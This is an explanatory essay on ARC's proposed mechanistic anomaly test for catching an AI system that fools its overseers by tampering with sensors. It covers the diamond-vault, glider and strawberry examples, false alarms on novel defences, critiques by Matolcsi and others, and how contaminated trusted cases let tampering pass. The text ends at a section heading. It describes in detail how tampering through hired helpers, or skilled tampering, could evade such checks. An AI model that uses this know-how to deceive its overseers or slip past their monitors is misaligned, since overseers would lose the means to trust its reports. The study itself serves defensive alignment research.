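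In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano gives an example from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *xⁿ* − *x* is a multiple of *n* for every whole number *x*, so trying a few values of *x* is a quick way to test whether a number is likely to be prime. The prime number 563 passes this test, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. Composite numbers that pass this way are called Carmichael numbers. They are rare, and as Christiano points out, they look nothing like numbers that are close to being prime.

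The test gives the same result for 561 and 563, but a small change that makes it also check intermediate steps of the calculation is enough to tell them apart. In 2022 Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms led to the same output and no efficient method could distinguish them. He asked readers for counterexamples and admitted that he had no general explanation for why none should exist. The proposal needs an efficient method to exist always, or nearly always, because the owner of a diamond can't use a difference that takes a billion years to find.

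### Gliders between two sensors

The vault is described too loosely to calculate with, so Christiano and colleagues also set out a version of their 2021 problem in the Game of Life. In this game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

In ARC's example, scientists know this world only through two sensors, A and B, each of which fires when its cell is alive. B fires exactly 100 steps after A on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times as often as would be expected by chance. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like. They train a model on the sensor readings, and the model learns to start with a large grid in which a random 10% of cells are alive, run the rules for 1,000 steps, and output the two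 sensors' readings.

ARC's explanation of the pattern starts with a crude estimate that treats all cells as independent. Under this assumption, the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. The second figure is much too low, because by then neighbouring cells are strongly correlated. More importantly, the estimate includes no connection between A and B, so it doesn't explain why the pattern occurs so often.

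The next step is to add the glider to the argument. Its five cells return to their original shape every four steps, one cell further right and one further down, so it takes exactly 100 steps to cover the 25 cells between the sensors. ARC puts the probability that a glider starts at any given place at about 0.004%. (It doesn't show the arithmetic, but five particular cells are all alive with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and multiplying that by the glider's four shapes would give this figure.) If nothing gets in the glider's way, both sensors fire at the right times.

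This raises the estimated rate of the pattern from 0.0001% to about 0.004%. The real rate exceeds chance by 0.0099 percentage points, so the argument accounts for about two-fifths of the excess. It leaves out gliders that form later in the run, and it overestimates how often a glider has a clear path because it underestimates how much "ash" (groups of cells that have settled into a stable state) there is. ARC says the estimate would be easy to improve. The test would need a better estimate, since a sub-explanation in ARC's example must account for 99.9% of the correlation before the test can use it.

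Even with this crude version, one can check a new case by looking at the grid inside the model to see whether a glider formed and had a clear path. The scientists don't need to understand the game to do this, but they do need access to the inside of their model. ARC speculates about how a finished test would classify some odd cases:

- **Two gliders.** One glider sets off A and a different one sets off B. No glider makes the whole trip, so this doesn't count as a glider travelling from A to B.
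- **A glider that crashes and has a successor.** A glider passes A and hits debris, and a new glider immediately forms nearby and heads for B. This doesn't count either. It resembles the fake diamond, in that the right kind of object is there at the start and at the end but isn't the same object.
- **A glider that survives a crash.** A glider hits one piece of debris and starts to fall apart, then hits a second piece that puts it back together. ARC says this "probably" doesn't count.

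The Alignment Research Center's post presents the first case as a small planning problem. The sensors are 50 cells apart on a 100 × 100 grid, and an agent can insert gliders at the edge. It could fake a traveller by sending two gliders with the right delay between them, much as a thief could tamper with two cameras separately. A planner using a working test would instead clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider down the diagonal.

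The third case is uncertain because a fuller explanation might include rescue by a second piece of debris as another way for a glider to reach B. If such rescues were common on the trusted cases, every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to include them, and the test would accept them. ARC doubts that any particular kind of rescue is common enough, but allows that there might be a systematic reason why many kinds of crash leave a glider on schedule. The verdict therefore depends on how often rescues happen, not on whether the glider that arrives is the one that set out.

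Coincidence needs more careful treatment here than in the vault example. Suppose the full explanation includes three ways for the pattern to occur, at the rates ARC uses for illustration. The shares in the table follow from those rates. ARC isn't sure that the third way, an acorn, could set off both sensors.

| Why B fires 100 steps after A | Rate per step | Share of all such patterns | Share of the excess over chance |
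|---|---|---|---|
| One glider crosses both sensors | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.975% |
| The sensors fire independently | 0.0001% | 2.4% | 0% |
| An acorn expands into both sensors | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.025% |

With a tolerance of 0.1%, the test flags acorns whichever share one uses. But if the scientists ask for an explanation of how often the *pattern* occurs, coincidences make up 2.4% of the occurrences. The explanation can't leave out that much, so the test would pass every coincidence as normal. If they ask instead for an explanation of the *correlation*, meaning how much more often the pattern occurs than chance predicts, coincidences contribute nothing and the test can flag them. ARC therefore suggests using the correlation, though it admits that it isn't clear what a correlation means in a single case. Coincidences are less of a problem for a diamond on camera, because random noise across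 millions of pixels almost never produces a picture of one.

### Strawberries

In the glider and diamond cases, the explanation covers how an object persists from one moment to the next. ARC's strawberry cases also raise the question of what makes something the right kind of object to begin with. They come from a problem that the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky often discusses, which is how to get a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC wants the test to work even if the plan is a complicated military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last strawberry in the world, and even if an equally complicated plan could deliver a fake that no human would detect.

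A strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour tend to occur together, and this is the regularity to be explained. ARC imagines a model that starts from a probability distribution over states of the world and then simulates physics in detail. In such a model, the explanation is that the world already contains objects with all the physical properties of a strawberry, that objects usually keep their properties over time, and that these properties produce the look and the taste. The world also contains strawberry seeds, whose genes occur together for their own historical reasons and which grow into more strawberries. ARC requires a sub-explanation to cover 99.9999% of the regularity, so the sub-explanation can omit mechanisms that account for up to one part in a million.

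| Case | Link that fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory builds an imitation with the right look and flavour | The look and flavour don't come from a strawberry's physical properties | Not a strawberry |
| A machine makes an atom-for-atom replica | The properties are right, but they occur together because a machine copied them | Not a strawberry |
| Scientists sequence a strawberry, synthesise the same genome and grow a plant from it | The genes are right, but they occur together because of the sequencing and synthesis | Not a strawberry |
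| A robot picks a strawberry, which gets smashed on the way, and someone rebuilds it | The properties are there at the end because someone restored them; the fruit didn't keep them | Not a strawberry |
| A robot picks a strawberry in a field and delivers it intact | None | Strawberry |

In the first three cases, the explanation fails at progressively earlier points in the fruit's history. The imitation lacks the right properties. The replica has them, but they didn't come from genes. The third fruit grew from the right genes by the usual biological processes, and only the origin of the genes is unusual. Most people would probably call it a strawberry. Whether the test should reject it depends on how much of a strawberry's past the explanation should include. The basic procedure includes all of it.

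The test rejects an imitation strawberry only if developers define the look and taste strictly enough that very few fakes pass among the trusted cases. If the explanation could leave out at most one trusted case in a million, and five in a million were good imitations, it would have to cover some of those imitations, and the test would then accept new ones too.

ARC is also less firm about the rebuilt strawberry than the table suggests. It says the rebuilt fruit should ideally count as a strawberry exactly when the smashed fruit would have, which developers can decide for themselves. If they care about where the fruit came from, the pulp is still strawberry and rebuilding it changes nothing, but if they care about an intact fruit, the strawberry ceased to exist in transit. The robot's delivery passes because the fruit keeps its properties all the way to the plate, although the test could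 flag the robot picker itself if no trusted case had one.

### Should a perfect copy fail?

The test rejects the exact replicas of the diamond and the strawberry, even though no examination of the objects could distinguish them from the originals. Christiano writes in ARC's post that this first seemed like a bug, but that he is now fairly convinced it is "exactly the right behavior". He gives the example of asking an AI to move him from one place to another. He doesn't want it to kill him and instantly put a perfect copy at the destination, even if the AI, from its "enlightened perspective", sees his atoms as constantly changing and having no fixed identity. A test that accepted exact copies would accept this plan, because every camera at the destination would show him arriving in good health.

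He also no longer thinks that "a particular configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry" is a plausible candidate for what developers should look for inside a model. He now wants to find whatever makes the properties of strawberries occur together in the model. In one model this might be a basic "strawberry" item in the starting conditions, and in another it might be the evolutionary history that all strawberries share. Copying the atoms reproduces neither of these, and a copying machine could have copied only some parts of the strawberry, so the presence of all the properties is evidence about the machine.

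One reader of the post objected to the example about travel. He would accept the replacement because he thinks a person *is* an information system, and a perfect copy preserves all the information. This is the familiar dispute over whether someone who steps into a teleporter survives the trip. Christiano's example doesn't settle the dispute, because it relies on an intuition that this reader doesn't share.

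But there is a reason to reject copies whether or not a person survives being copied. A test that wrongly rejects them rules out one way of travelling, and the AI can use another, while a test that wrongly accepts them permits killings that leave no evidence. Rejecting all copies also means the owner doesn't have to check their quality. A replica with a flaw too small for the cameras to detect looks the same on screen as a perfect one, and the test flags both.

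This argument is weaker for objects that people are happy to have copied. More recent versions of Yudkowsky's problem ask for *two* strawberries that are identical cell for cell, so the task is to make a copy. ARC thinks that its approach could still define "identical down to the cellular level", but that this would be more complicated and less interesting than getting a real strawberry onto a plate.

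The dispute also shows that the test checks something different from what developers would ask an honest reporter. Suppose two vaults have the same contents, atom for atom, at the end of an hour, but in one the diamond never moved and in the other a robber replaced it with a perfect replica. The Alignment Research Center's direct translator should answer yes in both cases if asked "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" The test passes the first vault and flags the second, so its verdict must depend on how the contents got there as well as on what they are now. This is consistent with Christiano's reply to Ramana Kumar, another commenter on the Center's post, that he is looking for a failure in which the explanation still applies although "the diamond isn't actually the same diamond".

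However, the test's result depends only on the mechanisms in the explanation and how much each contributes on the trusted cases, as with the glider that survives a crash, and not on whether a replica counts as the same thing as the original. If copying machines had produced a tenth of the strawberries in the trusted cases, every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to include copying, and the test would accept a replica. Similarly, if everyone in a society commuted by teleporter and the trusted cases recorded their arrivals as safe, the test would accept the plan that Christiano objects to. Its result matches his view rather than the reader's only because nobody in the trusted cases travels by teleporter.

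## Why might the test reject an honest but novel defence of the diamond?

The trusted cases determine which mechanisms count as normal, so an honest defence that never occurs among them counts as abnormal. Christiano describes this problem in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post and considers it much more severe than the false alarms from many small causes. He lists three routes to an image of a safe diamond:

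1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
2. Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops him.
3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors so that they show the same result.

The owner wants the test to pass a quiet day and a clever defence, and to flag tampering. Christiano believes the test can probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence, because the predictor computes the two differently. But the predictor also computes a clever defence differently from a quiet day, so the test might reject the defence too.

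Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases. The predictor may still model how a defence could stop a thief, just as it models tampering, but neither contributes more than a tiny amount to the good images in those cases. A sub-explanation that keeps only "nobody tries to steal it" is therefore plausibly good. It explains none of the image when a guard stops a thief or when a thief freezes the camera, so both plans score 0. Christiano describes this problem by saying that the method "may work too well".

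The owner can fix this for defences he already knows about. In the earlier worked example, the test accepted the guards because they stopped thieves often enough in the trusted cases. An owner with no burglaries on record could stage some. But he can't stage a defence that nobody has thought of, and such defences are a large part of why one would let an AI system run the vault.

Christiano argues that the test still lets a planner carry out plans no human could understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanism. For instance, a plan that talked every thief out of coming might pass if the predictor handled the rest of the day like any other quiet day. He also thinks false alarms matter less when the aim is to catch a model that behaved well only because it was in training. Developers could then let the test flag every unfamiliar situation for people to investigate.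 For ELK, however, he considers it "absolutely necessary" that the method work in new situations.

### A new cure and a familiar patient

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver objected that in most of the important cases, people want something to happen for an unusual reason. If an AI system designs a drug for a cancer that nobody can treat, nobody can check that it works "for the normal reason", because there are no past cures to compare it with. Vaniver accepted that there might be a normal reason for a patient to look healthy, but doubted that this would help with designs for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy.

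Christiano replied that the patient can remain healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear on camera for the normal one. The drug shrinks the tumour, the patient recovers, and light from the recovered patient reaches the lens. The early part of this chain can be new, provided the last part is the same as for any other healthy person. Similarly, a new defence may keep the diamond in the vault, but the diamond should then appear on camera for the usual reason.

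This reply identifies what the test should check, but the basic procedure can't check only that. Its explanation of a good image runs from the absence of thieves to the pixels, and the procedure doesn't specify where along that chain novelty stops being acceptable. Christiano pointed Vaniver to a possible repair in the appendix, though he was more confident in his choice of research problem than in the repair. He thought that anyone was unlikely to be able to say much about new situations before solving the simpler problem without them. His reply doesn't address the Dyson sphere, which is a harder case than the patient because nobody has trusted footage of a finished sphere.

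### A camera and a pressure plate

Christiano doesn't think the problem can be fixed with a single sensor. "The normal reason the camera shows a diamond" includes every event that leads to the image, and one sensor gives no way to pick out the event the owner cares about.

He therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond, which reports whether anything has disturbed the weight on it. The camera and the plate work in different ways, but both readings depend on whether the diamond is in place. They also depend on earlier events, such as the absence of thieves, so the method looks for their latest common cause, which is the diamond being in place. A clever defence affects the readings through that cause, by keeping the diamond in place, whereas tampering bypasses it and acts on the sensors.

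The repair uses this by changing what a sub-explanation has to do. The pattern on the trusted cases is now that the camera and the plate both look good, and a sub-explanation must still account for at least 1 − ε of it. On the new input, it must also account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately. Among the sub-explanations that meet these conditions, the test looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the two readings. If that sub-explanation leaves the agreement unexplained, the test flags the input.

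Christiano writes the sub-explanation as a set of links. Some lead from one event to another, such as "clever defence → diamond safe". Others lead from a variance (how much one quantity varies from case to case) to a covariance (how much two quantities vary together). The link "Var(diamond safe) → Cov(camera, plate)" represents the claim that the camera and plate readings vary together because the diamond is sometimes in place and sometimes not.

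| Link | What requires it | Can the sub-explanation omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft attempt → diamond safe | The trusted cases | No |
| Diamond safe → camera looks good; diamond safe → plate looks good | The trusted cases | No |
| Var(diamond safe) → Cov(camera, plate) | The agreement on the trusted cases | No |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Each separate reading, if a defence saved the diamond | Not on that input |
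| Tampering → camera looks good; tampering → plate looks good | Each separate reading, if someone tampered | Not on that input |
| Var(tampering) → Cov(camera, plate) | Nothing | Yes |

If a plan stops the thief with a clever defence, the sub-explanation can account for the camera's reading only through "clever defence → diamond safe → camera looks good". It needs the same defence to account for the plate's reading. It must also include the link from the diamond's variance to the covariance of the readings, because the trusted cases require it. Together these links explain why the readings agree, so every permitted sub-explanation explains the agreement, and the plan passes.

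When a thief tampers with both sensors, the sub-explanation can account for the camera by "tampering → camera looks good" and for the plate by "tampering → plate looks good". It can omit the link from tampering to the covariance, because tampering contributes almost nothing to the agreement on the trusted cases. Without that link, the sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the test flags the plan even though the thief is a common cause of both readings.

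The trusted cases do require the diamond's variance link in the following example. Suppose the sensors are perfect, the diamond is in place in 90% of the trusted cases, and the owner has openly taken it out for cleaning in the other 10%. If the readings were independent, both readings would look good in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. Both actually look good in 90%, and the difference of 0.09 is their covariance. A sub-explanation without the link predicts 81%, which is only nine-tenths of the true rate, so it isn't plausibly good.

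In general, if the diamond is in place in a share *P* of the cases, a sub-explanation without the link predicts *P*² and covers *P*²/*P* = *P* of the pattern. If the owner removes the diamond in one case in 2,000, the sub-explanation still covers 99.95%. That is within a tolerance of 0.1%, so the explanation can omit the link, and the test will again flag honest defences. The owner therefore needs the diamond to be openly absent in a larger fraction of the trusted cases than the tolerance ε. He could instead ask for an explanation of the covariance itself, as ARC does with gliders, but he would still need some absences, because readings that never vary have no covariance.

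The method also requires a way to measure agreement on a single input. One candidate is to multiply the two readings' departures from their averages, since the average of this product over all cases is the covariance. In the example, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 whenever both sensors look good, whether or not anyone tampered. Attributing that 0.01 to particular links is harder, but ARC thinks it is possible, at least with cumulant propagation.

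If the test ignores how the diamond came to be safe, it may also accept a fake. The latest common cause of these two readings may be "something with the look and weight of a diamond is on the plate" rather than "the diamond is safe". If the predictor represents the vault that way, a good enough fake shares the common cause with the real diamond. The robber's work would then count as a new reason for a familiar event, and the fake would pass. The basic test rejects a perfect replica because it considers the object's history, but the repair loosens that requirement. Christiano's answer to problems of this kind is that the real world has a far richer set of relationships than two sensors. For example, a minute-by-minute record of the diamond's position might restore the connection between the object on the plate now and the one that was there yesterday. But adding such relationships could also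 bring back some of the false alarms.

### The glider gun

ARC describes the same problem in the Game of Life. A glider gun is a pattern that sends out one glider after another. If a gun forms and its gliders cross sensor A and then sensor B, gliders caused the readings, but the basic test would still flag the readings because its explanation includes how gliders usually arise in the trusted cases, which is by chance in the random starting grid. The test therefore detects anomalies, including gliders with an unusual origin, when the scientists wanted it to detect gliders.

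They could add glider guns to the trusted cases, but only if they had reliable examples. ARC points out that guns might appear only in worlds that also contain complex AI systems, and those systems could tamper with the sensors in ways that fool the people labelling the cases. The vault's owner has the same problem if the only records of very ingenious defences come from a system that could have faked them.

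With the repair, an argument has to explain the correlation between A and B on the trusted cases, and why A and B each fired on the new input. ARC hopes that the trusted cases force the argument to include the general claim that a glider which passes A and meets no debris will set off B. To explain why B fired on the new input, the argument must then establish that a glider passed A and met no debris. Together, these two claims explain why B fired 100 steps after A, wherever the glider came from.

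If two separate gliders set off the sensors, an argument can explain each firing without connecting it to the others, so the test flags the input. The same is true if an acorn sets off the sensors.

This only works if an argument has to start from the beginning of the run. Otherwise, it could start with a glider already halfway between the sensors and explain why B fires without mentioning A. The correlation would then go unexplained even for an ordinary glider, and the test would raise the false alarm again.

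A closer parallel to a clever defence is a glider that reaches B only because machinery clears the debris ahead of it. ARC hopes the repaired test would accept this glider but is less sure about it than about the gun, because the machinery acts between the two sensors, on the stretch that the explanation covers. ARC thinks acceptance is more likely if the scientists ask why the firings are *exactly* 100 steps apart. The glider's speed explains that interval, whether or not machinery cleared its path.

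The strawberry-picking robot example also depends on the repair, because the test has to accept a new way for the fruit to reach the camera while still requiring the normal explanation of why its colour, shape and flavour occur together.

ARC was "just not sure" whether any of this would work. Christiano writes in his appendix that he and Xu had mostly set the idea aside until they knew more about how explanations and attribution would work.

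### How unusual is too unusual?

David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that the test can separate honest novelty from tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. None of the trusted cases involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would group this battle, fought with new physics, with uneventful days and still exclude sensor tampering.

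His example is also harder than the clever defence in Christiano's appendix. That defence keeps the diamond undisturbed, so everything afterwards is normal. In the harder example, something picks the diamond up and drops it, so part of the normal explanation for its staying put also fails. It is still the same diamond, and an owner would want the plan to pass.

According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed with him that a test based only on examples would flag cases like the nanobots, but disagreed with him about how often this would happen. He expected a false alarm whenever a thief brought a somewhat different type of drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had a working algorithm.

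How often the test rejects honest defences matters in practice. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan on mechanistic anomaly detection, assumes that many inputs in real use will differ somewhat from those in training, and rejects any solution that flags a large share of behaviour as suspicious. If Matolcsi's colleagues are right, alarms will be occasional and an owner can respond to one by choosing another plan, but if Matolcsi is right, there may be few other plans to choose from, because thieves keep buying new drills that call for new defences.

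ARC often avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by studying an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers start with a slow, trusted model and train a faster one to do the same tasks. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model does something that the slow one wouldn't. A defence with nanobots isn't anomalous under this definition if the trusted model would have chosen it too. The developers need to detect disagreements in about the time the fast model takes, so they can't run the slow one to check.

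Matolcsi accepts that this clarifies the question but doubts that it helps answer it. As he understood the plan, ARC would look for parts of the two models that play equivalent roles. He gives the example of a strong chess network and a search of every line of play. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search. An explanation of their agreement would have to rest on something other than matching parts, and he thinks developers would again rely on examples.

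### Removing part of a plan

The later proposal that Matolcsi describes relies on tampering being fragile, rather than on comparing a plan with past cases. Incomplete tampering leaves the sensors contradicting one another. If the AI system has frozen both cameras, removing the action that froze the second leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the system has protected the diamond honestly, removing the action that locked the door lets the thief in, but the cameras still agree because both show an empty pedestal.

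Developers would ask the predictor what the cameras would show if the vault carried out only some of the proposed actions. If any subset led to contradictory images, they would conclude that the full plan involves tampering. A nanobot defence could pass, however strange it is, because carrying out only part of it would lose the diamond without producing contradictory images.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers an older version of the idea, the hope that covert tampering resembles visible tampering because the two share steps. Matolcsi also regards the two-sensor method of 2022 as a precursor. That method and the version Matolcsi describes both rely on agreement between sensors, but the first removes links from an explanation, while the second mostly removes actions from a plan.

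Matolcsi calls the proposal clever and thinks it may be useful in some cases, but he raises four objections. The first is that nobody knows how to do it in a principled way, and he sees little connection to heuristic arguments. If the actions were written in English, one could delete half the sentences and see how the prediction changed. If they were in a code that only the models understand, developers could still delete or alter pieces of it at random, or add noise to a model's activations and watch for signs of deception. Matolcsi supports such experiments, which people sometimes call "getting the AI drunk", but they don't require ARC's theory of explanation. He suspects that ARC added the proposal after realising that the original test fails in new situations, though he invites correction from anyone who knows the history better. Christiano's appendix is some evidence against that suspicion,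 because in it he already considers which parts of an explanation one can drop and still account for the sensors' agreement. The appendix doesn't answer the complaint that nobody had developed the idea since.

Matolcsi next objects that the test could take too much computing time, because a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. He isn't very worried and expects some efficient search to work. Removing one action at a time would often be enough, and that takes only 40 checks. A planner could defeat this shortcut by freezing each camera in two ways, so that no single removal restores the true picture. The search would then have to find both actions for one camera and remove them together.

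His two remaining objections are about plans the check would misjudge. Each invented example below has two cameras and a thief trying to take the diamond.

| Full plan | Part removed | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | Bolting the door | Empty | Empty | Pass, correctly |
| Freeze both cameras and let the thief in | Freezing camera 2 | Diamond | Empty | Flag, correctly |
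| Hire someone to freeze both cameras and let the thief in | Hiring the helper | Empty | Empty | Pass, wrongly |
| Bolt the door and guard both cameras from a thief who wants to freeze them | Bolting the door and guarding camera 2 | Empty | Diamond | Flag, wrongly |

#### Tampering by hired helpers

An AI system could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. Its own plan would then contain no separate action for each camera. Without the hiring, nobody would tamper and all the cameras would show that the diamond is gone, so the plan would look exactly like an honest one.

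As Matolcsi understands it, heuristic explanations are supposed to solve this. The explanation of the good images would include the claims "the helpers will tamper with one camera" and "the helpers will tamper with the other", and one could remove either claim even though no action in the plan corresponds to it. But he never understood how this would work for honest plans. For example, a bolted door protects a diamond partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted images would still be consistent if one removed the constancy of gravity from the explanation. The two-sensor method avoids some of this difficulty because it removes only links that aren't needed to explain the trusted cases, and gravity certainly is needed.

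The predictor also may not represent the helpers' work step by step. It may instead predict that the cameras will show a diamond because the helpers are competent and have agreed to make that happen. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a companion post, Matolcsi warns that an explanation based on the helpers' goals doesn't distinguish helpers who protect the diamond from helpers who fake it.

A 2026 reply posted under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* agrees with the warning. The reply is evidently by Christiano, because its writer had recently returned to ARC and he announced his own return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He writes that if an AI system builds another to do a job, both the people and the first system will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC's agenda does not guarantee that an aligned system will solve this problem for its successors, just as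 it does not guarantee success at other difficult tasks. This limit is reasonable, but it covers only helpers whose intentions are in doubt. If the predictor knows that the hired men will freeze the cameras, the owner still needs a way to find that out.

#### A thief who attacks the cameras

The last objection also concerns false alarms. Suppose the thief plans to take the diamond and freeze the cameras, and the AI system honestly prevents both. If we remove the actions that protect the diamond and one camera, the thief takes the diamond and freezes that camera. The frozen camera still shows the diamond, while the other shows an empty pedestal. Because the images contradict each other, the check flags the AI system for tampering that only the thief attempted.

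Competent thieves usually target the cameras, so this case isn't far-fetched. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution. The two-sensor method may do better in theory, because it examines the full plan, in which the diamond is safe and both cameras work, rather than what would have happened without the guards. A sub-explanation has to include the guards to account for each camera's reading, and the diamond's presence then explains why the readings agree.

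Matolcsi considers this objection somewhat serious but worries more about the others, and most of all that nobody knows how to implement any of the proposal. He also warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking and may have misrepresented it. In particular, he may have failed to grasp a sensible version based on removing parts of explanations. ARC has nevertheless directed readers of its blog to his posts.

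### What ARC has said since

In a 2025 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that seemed most serious. The researcher said that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them, but that in the short term ARC would focus on being able to explain neural networks at all.

ARC's priorities have moved further in that direction since then. Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "optional" ingredient of ARC's agenda in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still believes explanations will let developers train models on the causes of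 what they observe, but that he has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the main obstacle.

In the comments there, he describes a use of explanations that doesn't require a plan to resemble anything in the past. Developers would use an explanation of the model to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated a given incident. A novel defence should do well by this standard, since investigators who opened the vault after the nanobot battle would find the diamond, while frozen cameras should do badly because investigators would find an empty pedestal.

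The estimate doesn't help if the deception is good enough to survive an investigation. Christiano suggests asking about a more drastic investigation, in which people shut down all the AI systems at the most incriminating moment and then look around. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof". He writes that ARC will eventually have to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes behind observations, not just the observations themselves.

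## What breaks when tampering already occurs in the trusted cases?

So far we have assumed that a diamond that looks safe in a trusted case is almost always safe. If that assumption is wrong, the explanation of the good images includes tampering as one of the ordinary ways they come about, and the test may accept a frozen camera as normal.

The test uses two sets of data, and the assumption concerns only the second. Developers train the predictor on the first set, then run the trained predictor on the second, the reference distribution, to find the explanation π. The Alignment Research Center's post also calls the second set a "training set", which makes the two easy to confuse.

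Tampering in the first set mostly helps. A predictor that has learned from hacked cameras can represent a theft hidden by a frozen picture, and the test relies on that representation to distinguish the frozen picture from a live one. Tampering causes problems when it enters the reference distribution, which is what "contamination" means here.

The main text of Matolcsi's post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, assumes no tampering in the trusted cases, but its appendix requires only that the bad reasons together stay below the tolerance ε. A 2025 experimental paper with the same title contrasts its assumptions with those of Hayase and colleagues (2021), who had no trusted dataset and relied on anomalies being rare. The paper instead assumes a trusted dataset and does not rely on anomalies being rare. ARC's procedure combines elements of both approaches, because developers choose cases they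 trust but can tolerate a little tampering among them.

### Why a clean set is hard to certify

Inspecting the trusted cases and discarding suspicious ones removes only the tampering that people notice, and successful tampering goes unnoticed. In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC describes the general problem that, almost by assumption, overseers can't tell from their observations whether an AI system did its task or successfully deceived them. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu imagines one surviving human, trapped in a box with access to every sensor ever made, who still can't tell whether everyone else is dead. That person also couldn't confirm that a set of trusted cases was free of tampering.

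Inspection can miss the tampering that is hardest to detect. Suppose an owner has 10,000 cases with good images, and someone tampered with the camera in 100 of them, crudely in 80 and skilfully in 20. His inspectors find and remove all the crude cases but none of the skilful ones. The total share of tampering falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but skilful tampering is as common as before. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the test will probably then flag crude tampering and pass skilful tampering, just as the inspectors did.

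This resembles the weakness of the human simulator, which copies the labellers' mistakes. A single mistaken label can give the simulator a better score than an honest reporter, but tampering doesn't affect the test if it stays within the tolerance.

An owner might try to measure the contamination by thoroughly investigating a random sample. To be 95% confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1% of his good images, he would have to investigate about 3,000 of them and find no tampering. If his investigators miss half of all tampering, he needs about 6,000. No sample is large enough to rule out a kind of tampering that they always miss.

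Xu uses similar reasoning when he says that an AI system that killed nobody in a million samples can't be killing people at a rate much above one in a million, because people would have seen it happen. That reasoning works for a disaster people can see, but not for a theft hidden by a convincing picture. Xu tells Filan that he is assuming a clean set, which he acknowledges may be unreasonable.

Even if a perfect investigation confirmed that no trusted case involved tampering, the predictor might still give tampering some probability in those cases. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 trusted cases a stranger stood near the camera, and the predictor gives each of those a 10% chance that the stranger will steal the diamond and freeze the picture. Tampering then contributes 100 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.001 to the average predicted probability that the diamond appears safe. If the diamond appears safe in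 90% of cases and ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation can leave out only 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which is too little to exclude tampering. The test would therefore accept tampering as normal even though it never occurred in the trusted cases.

The owner could discard every case with a stranger near the camera. But those may also be the cases in which a guard stepped in, so he would lose some of the honest defences he wants the test to recognise. Training the predictor on data with a lot of tampering could make this worse if it raises the predictor's estimate of how often strangers are thieves.

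### How much contamination is too much?

In the earlier worked example, five separate reasons made the diamond appear safe in a fraction *P* = 0.9 of the trusted cases. Guards stopped a thief with probability 0.005, and a thief tampered with the camera with probability 0.0001. The test flags a reason when its probability is at most ε*P*.

Now let tampering become more common, and let quiet nights become slightly less common so that *P* stays at 0.9.

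| Probability of tampering | Tolerance ε | Allowance ε*P* | Verdict on tampering | Verdict on guards (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Flag | Pass |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0027 | Flag | Pass |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0027 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0108 | Flag | Flag |
| Four kinds at 0.0005 each | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Flag | Pass |

If tampering occurs in a fraction 0.002 of the trusted cases and ε is 0.001, a sub-explanation that ignores tampering loses more than ε allows. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must therefore include tampering, so the test does not flag the next frozen camera. The test gives no sign of the contamination, because a contaminated trusted set produces fewer alarms than a clean one.

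Raising ε to 0.003 fixes this without flagging the guards. Any value from about 0.0022 up to just under 0.0056 works. The lower limit is tampering's share of the good images, and the upper limit is the guards' share. The lower limit rises as tampering becomes more common, and once thieves tamper as often as guards stop them, no suitable value remains. When the probability of tampering is 0.01, flagging it requires an ε of at least 0.0111. The table uses 0.012, which flags the guards as well.

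The test can still work with a moderate amount of contamination if the owner knows about it. The mechanisms he wants the test to accept must be more common than the tampering he wants it to flag, and he must set ε between the two frequencies. An owner who doesn't know his trusted set is contaminated has no reason to raise ε.

#### One kind of tampering or four

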